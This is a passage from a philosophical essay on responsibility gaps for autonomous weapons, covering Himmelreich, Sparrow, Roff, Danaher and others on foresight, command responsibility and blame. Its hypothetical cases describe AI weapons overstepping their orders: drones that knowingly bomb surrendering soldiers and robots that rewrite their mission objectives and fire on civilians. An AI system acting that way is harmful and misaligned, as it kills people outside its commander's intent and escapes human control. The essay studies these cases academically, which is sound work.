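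Sparrow's reason would be that the weapon chose its victims. A family that asks why their son died can learn why the commander sent the drone, but no one can answer for the drone's reasons for picking him out. This argument is strong in Sparrow's case, where the machine knowingly attacks soldiers who have surrendered. It is weaker in Himmelreich's, where the drone mistakes its victims for legitimate targets. There the commander can say that the drone made an error and that errors of this kind were a known risk, which is about as much as anyone could say of a stray shell.

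Himmelreich can meet Sparrow's demand if it only requires someone to give an answer. If it requires someone to be responsible for the killing itself, Himmelreich has not met it and would do better to adopt a tracing theory or an account like Kiener's.

### Other accounts of the gap

Oimann (2023), in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, a survey of the debate about lethal autonomous weapon systems, argues that some who deny responsibility gaps are answering the wrong question. According to Oimann, those who worry about gaps mean only that we cannot hold a weapon's individual users morally responsible, after the fact, for events it caused. Pointing out that engineers had duties when they designed the weapon does not address this worry. A manufacturer's responsibility for the safety of a rifle, for example, does not replace the shooter's responsibility for using it.

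Oimann directs this criticism at Köhler, Roughley and Sauer, and at Marino and Tamburrini, not at Himmelreich. Most of it does not apply to him, because the commander is an individual user and Himmelreich is concerned with moral responsibility after the fact. But he holds the commander responsible only for risking the bombing, which is the event the weapon caused. Köhler, Roughley and Sauer likewise argue that we can always hold responsible those who risked harm, so this part of Oimann's criticism also applies to Himmelreich.

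On some definitions, a gap can exist even when someone is responsible. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, defines a gap as a mismatch between the amount of responsibility we firmly expect someone to bear and the amount leading theories allow us to assign. If a storm destroys a house despite every reasonable precaution, the owner may expect someone to be responsible, but this expectation is not justified, so there is no gap. If a drone bombs surrendering soldiers, a commander answerable for a small risk might bear some responsibility, but less than we expect. Da Silva also points out that filling a gap in answerability need not fill one in accountability. Even if the commander explains everything, the soldiers' families might still feel that someone deserves blame.

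Da Silva's account helps to show that Himmelreich, in reinterpreting our intuitions, is trying to lower our expectations from having someone who is responsible for the killing to having someone who answers for the risk. Whether he succeeds depends on how firmly we still expect someone to be responsible for the killing after considering cases like artillery.

Da Silva's overview, *Responsibility Gaps*, is not fully reliable about Himmelreich. It says his 2019 paper uses the Exxon Valdez oil spill as a possible example of a responsibility gap, but the paper contains no such example. Later, it lists him among writers who find people with enough control for "full responsibility". Himmelreich claims less, because he thinks that control only partly grounds responsibility and that the commander is not responsible for the bombing as such.

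Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) argue in *Artificial agents* that there are no responsibility gaps because the concept is incoherent. They define a gap as a situation in which blame is fitting for something an artificial agent did, but no human can be blamed for it. If blame is fitting, they argue, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can only be a reason to do what is possible. So if blame is fitting, someone can be blamed, and there is no gap.

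Himmelreich's definition requires only that a human who did the same thing would be responsible, not that blame be fitting, so this argument does not apply to it directly. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks criticise that condition separately, as an "anthropomorphic mistake". They ask why we should compare a minimal agent with an adult human and not with a young child, whom nobody would blame. The comparison with a child seems more apt, but it doesn't show that there is nothing to answer for. If an adult gives a gun to a small child who then shoots someone, we don't blame the child, but we certainly want the adult to explain. Still, their criticism could help Himmelreich. If his comparison with a human is a mistake, then a case can meet his three conditions without anything being wrong, and the gap left by his own definition matters less.

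Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that people are often indirectly to blame for what an artificial agent does, for example because they built it negligently. If no one was at fault, they say, the harm was an accident. Himmelreich could agree and add that even a blameless commander owes an explanation.

They propose that we worry about "control gaps" instead. An agent has a control gap if the control it has falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate, so that it exposes other people to an unacceptable risk. A drunk driver has such a gap, but a sober driver who crashes because the sun was in their eyes may not. They add that the acceptable level of risk may be lower for machines than for humans. The idea of a control gap adds a limit on acceptable risk, which Himmelreich's account of control lacks. If that limit were 1% (an invented figure), sending a drone with a 2% risk would be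 wrong even if it killed no one.

In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) also argues that the current concept of a responsibility gap is defective, and proposes two replacements. An "epistemic responsibility gap" is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame, while a "control misalignment" is a problem with how control is distributed. Investigators of the bombing could look for both. They might know who ordered the mission but not whether poor testing or a rash order led to the deaths, and they might find that the commander had too little say over where the drone could attack. They could settle these matters without first deciding whether the commander is responsible for outcome A or only for outcome B.

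## Foresight, blame and the comparison with subordinates

When the drone bombs surrendering soldiers, it does the opposite of what the commander ordered and hoped for. Himmelreich uses a case called Failed Rescue to argue that this does not excuse the commander. An injured climber will die without help, and everyone knows that a rescue would be risky. The commander of a mountain rescue team orders the rangers to attempt it. The attempt fails, and the climber and one ranger die.

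Himmelreich thinks the commander is responsible for the two deaths, despite having wanted to save a life. Others can demand an explanation of why the commander took the risk, and perhaps an apology, but they may have no grounds for blame. Whether they do depends on what evidence the commander had and whether a person in that role should take such a risk. A commander who ignored a known approaching storm would be reckless, and one who never checked the forecast would be negligent. Both would deserve blame. Similarly, it would be reckless to send a drone to accept a town's surrender after reading a test report showing that it cannot recognise a white flag, and negligent to send it without reading the report.

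The ranger's death is a better parallel for the bombing than the climber's. The ranger would have been safe without the order, whereas the climber would certainly have died. Both options carried a risk of harm for the climber, and Himmelreich's claim about control does not cover such choices. But the ranger had taken a job in which such orders are normal. The surrendering soldiers had not accepted any comparable risk, and had done what the laws of war require of people who want to be spared. They seem to be owed more of an answer than the ranger is. Failed Rescue also leaves out what troubles Sparrow most, which is that the weapon itself chose to kill.

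### What the commander could foresee

Responsibility is usually thought to require both control and some knowledge or foresight. A commander who had control might still fail to meet the second requirement, the epistemic condition. Roff (2011), in *Command Responsibility and Lethal Autonomous Robots*, gives a legal version of this objection. In her scenario, set in 2034, several American robots rewrite their mission objectives during a large assault and fire on civilians and the few friendly troops present. Roff argues that nobody can control such learning machines, and that their commander lacks both the knowledge and the control that the law requires. She also rejects strict liability, which would hold commanders liable whatever they knew, because she thinks it would ruin the legal doctrine.

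Himmelreich also attributes the objection from foresight to Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016). But Danaher sets military cases aside, and his remarks about foresight concern manufacturers and programmers, who are further from the battlefield than a commander. A commander knows where the weapon is going and who is likely to be there.

In reply, Himmelreich says that we expect people to foresee more when the stakes are high and when their role involves making decisions that affect others. Neither humans nor machines can perfectly tell legitimate targets from illegitimate ones, and any commander can foresee that mistakes might happen. Armies will also test autonomous weapons before using them and tell commanders how likely a malfunction is. He thinks a responsibility gap due to lack of foresight is therefore less likely than one might suppose, though he does not think this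 settles the matter.

This is convincing for a drone that misidentifies its targets, since tests would look for that kind of mistake. It is less convincing for Roff's robots, because a commander can expect a few targeting errors without foreseeing that the weapons will turn on their own side. The commander may foresee that something could go wrong, but that is true of every mission, so if foreseeing that were enough, the epistemic condition would never excuse anyone.

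Testing is also less informative about rare and strange failures. Suppose a weapon completes 300 test missions without rewriting its objectives (the numbers are invented). If the true rate of such failures were 1%, the chance of 300 clean missions would still be about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The tests therefore cannot confidently rule out a rate just under 1%, or nearly ten such failures per 1,000 missions. If the weapon keeps learning after the tests, even this estimate may no longer apply.

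However, a commander who cannot predict what a weapon will do can still know that it is unpredictable. According to *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, the ethical problem with military AI is that its behaviour may not be predictable enough, and humanitarian law requires commanders to reasonably foresee the effects of the weapons they use. On this view, unpredictability is a reason not to deploy a weapon, and it does not excuse a commander who knew about it and deployed the weapon anyway. If Roff is right about learning machines, commanders who have heard her argument can hardly plead ignorance.

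A commander has a better excuse if there was good reason to trust the weapon and it then did something nobody had imagined. Blaming the commander would be unfair. The commander could still explain what the tests covered and why they seemed sufficient, so some answerability remains. But this would explain why the commander trusted the weapon, and would tell the victims' families very little about the atrocity.

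### Errors of belief and errors of intent

Himmelreich calls his drone's mistake about the surrendering soldiers an error of belief. The weapon in Sparrow's example, which knowingly bombs soldiers who have surrendered, makes an error of intent. Himmelreich thinks his argument applies to both. The commander risks either error by deploying the weapon, and Himmelreich's claims about foresight do not depend on why the mission goes wrong.

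He is right that the commander has the same control in both cases. But errors of intent may be harder to foresee. An army can estimate how often a drone mistakes surrendering soldiers for fighters by showing it many examples of each. It would be harder to estimate how often a drone would take revenge, as Sparrow's weapon may have done, because tests may not give it anything to avenge.

Sparrow argues that the commander is excused because the weapon made the choice. In a note, Himmelreich quotes Sparrow's comparison with artillery to support the claim that unpredictability alone does not excuse a commander. Sparrow rejects the comparison for weapons that really choose their own targets, so the quotation helps Himmelreich answer the objection from foresight but not Sparrow's main argument.

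Another agent's choice often does affect whom we blame. If a woman lends her neighbour a kitchen knife and he unexpectedly stabs someone, we blame him and not her. This seems to be because he can answer for what he did. But a man who lets an aggressive dog loose in a playground cannot defend himself by pointing out that the dog chose whom to bite. Danaher mentions in a note that the law could adapt its rules on the control and care of animals to cover robots.

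Himmelreich assumes that the weapon is a merely minimal agent, so he can say that it is more like the dog than the neighbour. Sparrow would place it somewhere between them, with child soldiers, and would then have to explain why an agent's choice excuses the commander even when that agent cannot be responsible. Simpson and Müller deny that such a choice excuses the commander, whether a robot or a child soldier makes it.

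This seems to me the weakest step in Sparrow's argument, but the comparison with the dog is also limited, because the dog's owner was plainly careless and the commander may not have been. If a well-trained dog with no history of aggression bites a child, the owner should certainly explain and apologise, but we would hesitate to say the owner did anything wrong.

### The comparison with soldiers

Himmelreich compares an autonomous weapon to a human subordinate. He thinks there is good reason to hold commanders responsible for what their soldiers do, and he quotes a 2014 US Army regulation under which commanders are responsible for "everything their command does or fails to do". He uses the comparison to make his view plausible and then argues for it separately.

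The regulation supports Himmelreich less than it might seem to. An army that makes a commander responsible for everything is mostly assigning a job, and this is the forward-looking responsibility that he sets aside. If a private steals a car, the commander may have to deal with it, but that doesn't make the commander guilty of theft.

A soldier, unlike a weapon, can also share the blame or bear all of it. Suppose a soldier deliberately kills prisoners, against orders and despite good training and supervision. The soldier is to blame, and the commander may only have to explain how it happened. Now suppose a drone does the same thing, and its commander was just as careful. This commander has done nothing worse than the first one and deserves no more blame, so nobody bears the blame that the soldier would have borne.

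Replacing a soldier with a drone removes much less blame when the error is one of belief. If a careful soldier shot at surrendering troops because fog hid their white flag, we would probably not blame the soldier much, so very little blame is lost when a drone makes the same reasonable mistake. The comparison with soldiers therefore supports Himmelreich best in his own example and worst in Sparrow's, which gives us a reason to separate two kinds of error that he treats alike.

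Criminal law does not hold commanders liable for everything their soldiers do. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, a military commander is liable for crimes committed by subordinates only if three conditions hold:

1. The commander had effective control over them.
2. The commander knew, or should have known, that they were committing the crimes or about to do so.
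3. The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them for investigation and prosecution.

An earlier case shows why the conditions matter. The United States executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita in 1946 for crimes his troops had committed in the Philippines. Danaher recounts that communications had broken down and Yamashita was allegedly unaware of what they were doing. The verdict was controversial, and later versions of the doctrine were less strict.

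The doctrine does not fit autonomous weapons well. A commander who has lost contact with a drone can no longer stop its attack, and may have had no warning of its first unlawful strike. Nobody can punish the drone, although the commander can ground it and report what happened. The doctrine also presupposes that a subordinate committed a crime, and it is doubtful that a minimal agent can. The doctrine would fit better if the commander learned of the bombing and sent the same drone out again without repairs.

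Writers disagree about how useful the doctrine is for autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *Who's to Blame (Part 5)* describes command responsibility as the most obvious way to hold people accountable for these weapons, and foreseeability as at most a side issue for the doctrine. Matthew Miller's *Command Responsibility* (2021; not the Miller discussed earlier) proposes the doctrine as a model for defining meaningful human control. Roff thinks it cannot apply to learning robots at all, and that legal responsibility for violations of *jus in bello* will therefore disappear.

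Roff may be right about the doctrine as it stands, at least for a first attack that nobody expected. But her conclusion about legal responsibility in general goes too far, because the law can also judge commanders for their own attacks. An officer who knowingly shells a crowded market commits a crime even if no subordinate disobeyed. A court could likewise ask whether launching this weapon in this place was lawful, given what the commander knew about it. This would treat the drone as a weapon rather than a soldier, and a careful commander would probably be acquitted.

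### When people want someone to blame

If nobody is convicted, the families of the dead may feel that an explanation is not enough. Danaher calls this kind of problem a "retribution gap". People who suffer harm look for a wrongdoer who deserves punishment, and as robots do more harm, there will more often be no such person. Robots cannot deserve punishment, and their makers may not have intended the harm or been reckless about it. As evidence for the desire to punish, Danaher cites experiments in which people punish those who break a group's rules even when the punishers end up worse off. In other studies, people say they favour deterrence but in practice punish according to the offender's blameworthiness.

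Danaher's argument also applies to commanders, although he is writing about everyday robots and does not object to their use. He holds that retribution is appropriate only for someone who intended the harm, was reckless, or was grossly negligent. By this standard, neither a careful commander nor a slightly careless one deserves retribution.

A strict retributivist might say there is then no gap to worry about, since nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. Danaher accepts this but thinks the unsatisfied desire to punish could still do damage. People might lose trust in the law and take revenge themselves, or they might punish a scapegoat. Scapegoating seems a particular danger on Himmelreich's account, because he wants the commander to come forward, explain the decision and perhaps apologise. Grieving relatives could easily take this as a confession.

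Danaher considers a proposal to announce in advance that a company's senior managers will bear command responsibility for its robots, which would give them fair warning and a strong reason to be careful. He replies that a strict rule would punish people who do not deserve it, as many think happened to Yamashita, while a more relaxed rule could leave nobody to punish. An army would face the same choice. An officer who took command knowing the rule would have had fair warning, but could still object to being punished despite doing nothing wrong.

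It may be better to accept that some wrongful deaths are nobody's fault. Simpson and Müller give the example of a bridge, which must meet a standard of reliability that they call its tolerance level. If the engineers put too much sand in the concrete and the bridge collapses under an ordinary load, they are to blame. But if it collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame, because the money needed to make the bridge withstand such a flood could have done more good elsewhere. Blameless failures of this kind lie outside the tolerance level, which means nobody was required to prevent them.

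Simpson and Müller apply the same reasoning to autonomous weapons. They suggest that it could be permissible to deploy weapons that attack, say, one non-combatant for every 100 combatants, and that nobody would then be blameworthy for those deaths. But they require that the weapons put the enemy's non-combatants at less risk than an all-human army would, and that the risk be as low as technologically feasible. Soldiers who have surrendered should have the same protection. If human patrols attacked surrendered soldiers on 1% of missions and drones did so on 2% (again, invented figures), sending the drones would be wrong even if each commander followed the instructions perfectly.

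Simpson and Müller, like Himmelreich, separate responsibility from blame. They say that a company whose malaria drug makes a few patients hallucinate is responsible for this harm, and may owe compensation, even if it was right to sell the drug. One patient's hallucinations cannot show whether the drug is safe enough, since that depends on how many other patients have them. Similarly, one bombing cannot show whether the drone met the required standard, so investigators would have to look at its record over many missions. A family that asks about one death would therefore receive an answer largely about other missions.

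This account suits errors of belief better than errors of intent. Simpson and Müller think that blameless malfunctions occur in machines with relatively little autonomy, and they conjecture that these machines are distinguished by their inability to revise the ends their programmers gave them. A drone that adopts revenge as an end has revised its ends, so treating its attack like a rare flood is not enough. Simpson and Müller would instead look for fault among the people who armed and deployed it.

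Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, also hold that harms caused by machines are either blameless or indirectly someone's fault. They name designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers and regulators as candidates for indirect blame, but not commanders. There seems to be no good reason to leave commanders out. In their later paper, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that someone who sabotages a car may be indirectly responsible for the accident, even though someone else was driving. A commander who sends a drone to a place where soldiers are about to surrender, knowing that it cannot recognise a surrender, could be indirectly to blame in much the same way.

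Hindriks and Veluwenkamp treat unacceptable risk as the real problem, rather than the commander's feelings of guilt or the public's anger. People can ask whether a risk is acceptable before anyone dies. This view also puts some of the burden on whoever approved the weapon, since a commander cannot usually redesign it. But an acceptable average risk does not make every mission acceptable. A drone that is safe enough over open sea may be far too dangerous beside a prison camp, and the commander chooses where to use it.

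Veluwenkamp and Hindriks add that people cannot escape blame by deliberately using a machine to do wrong, because setting it up to do so is itself blameworthy. A commander who wanted the surrendering soldiers dead, and chose a drone likely to miss their white flag, would be to blame for their deaths. This bombing might look like an accident. According to *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, AI systems can keep detailed records of the information they processed and the options they rejected, which could provide evidence against a commander. Investigators would also need the commander's orders and the test reports, because the drone's records alone would not show why the commander chose it.
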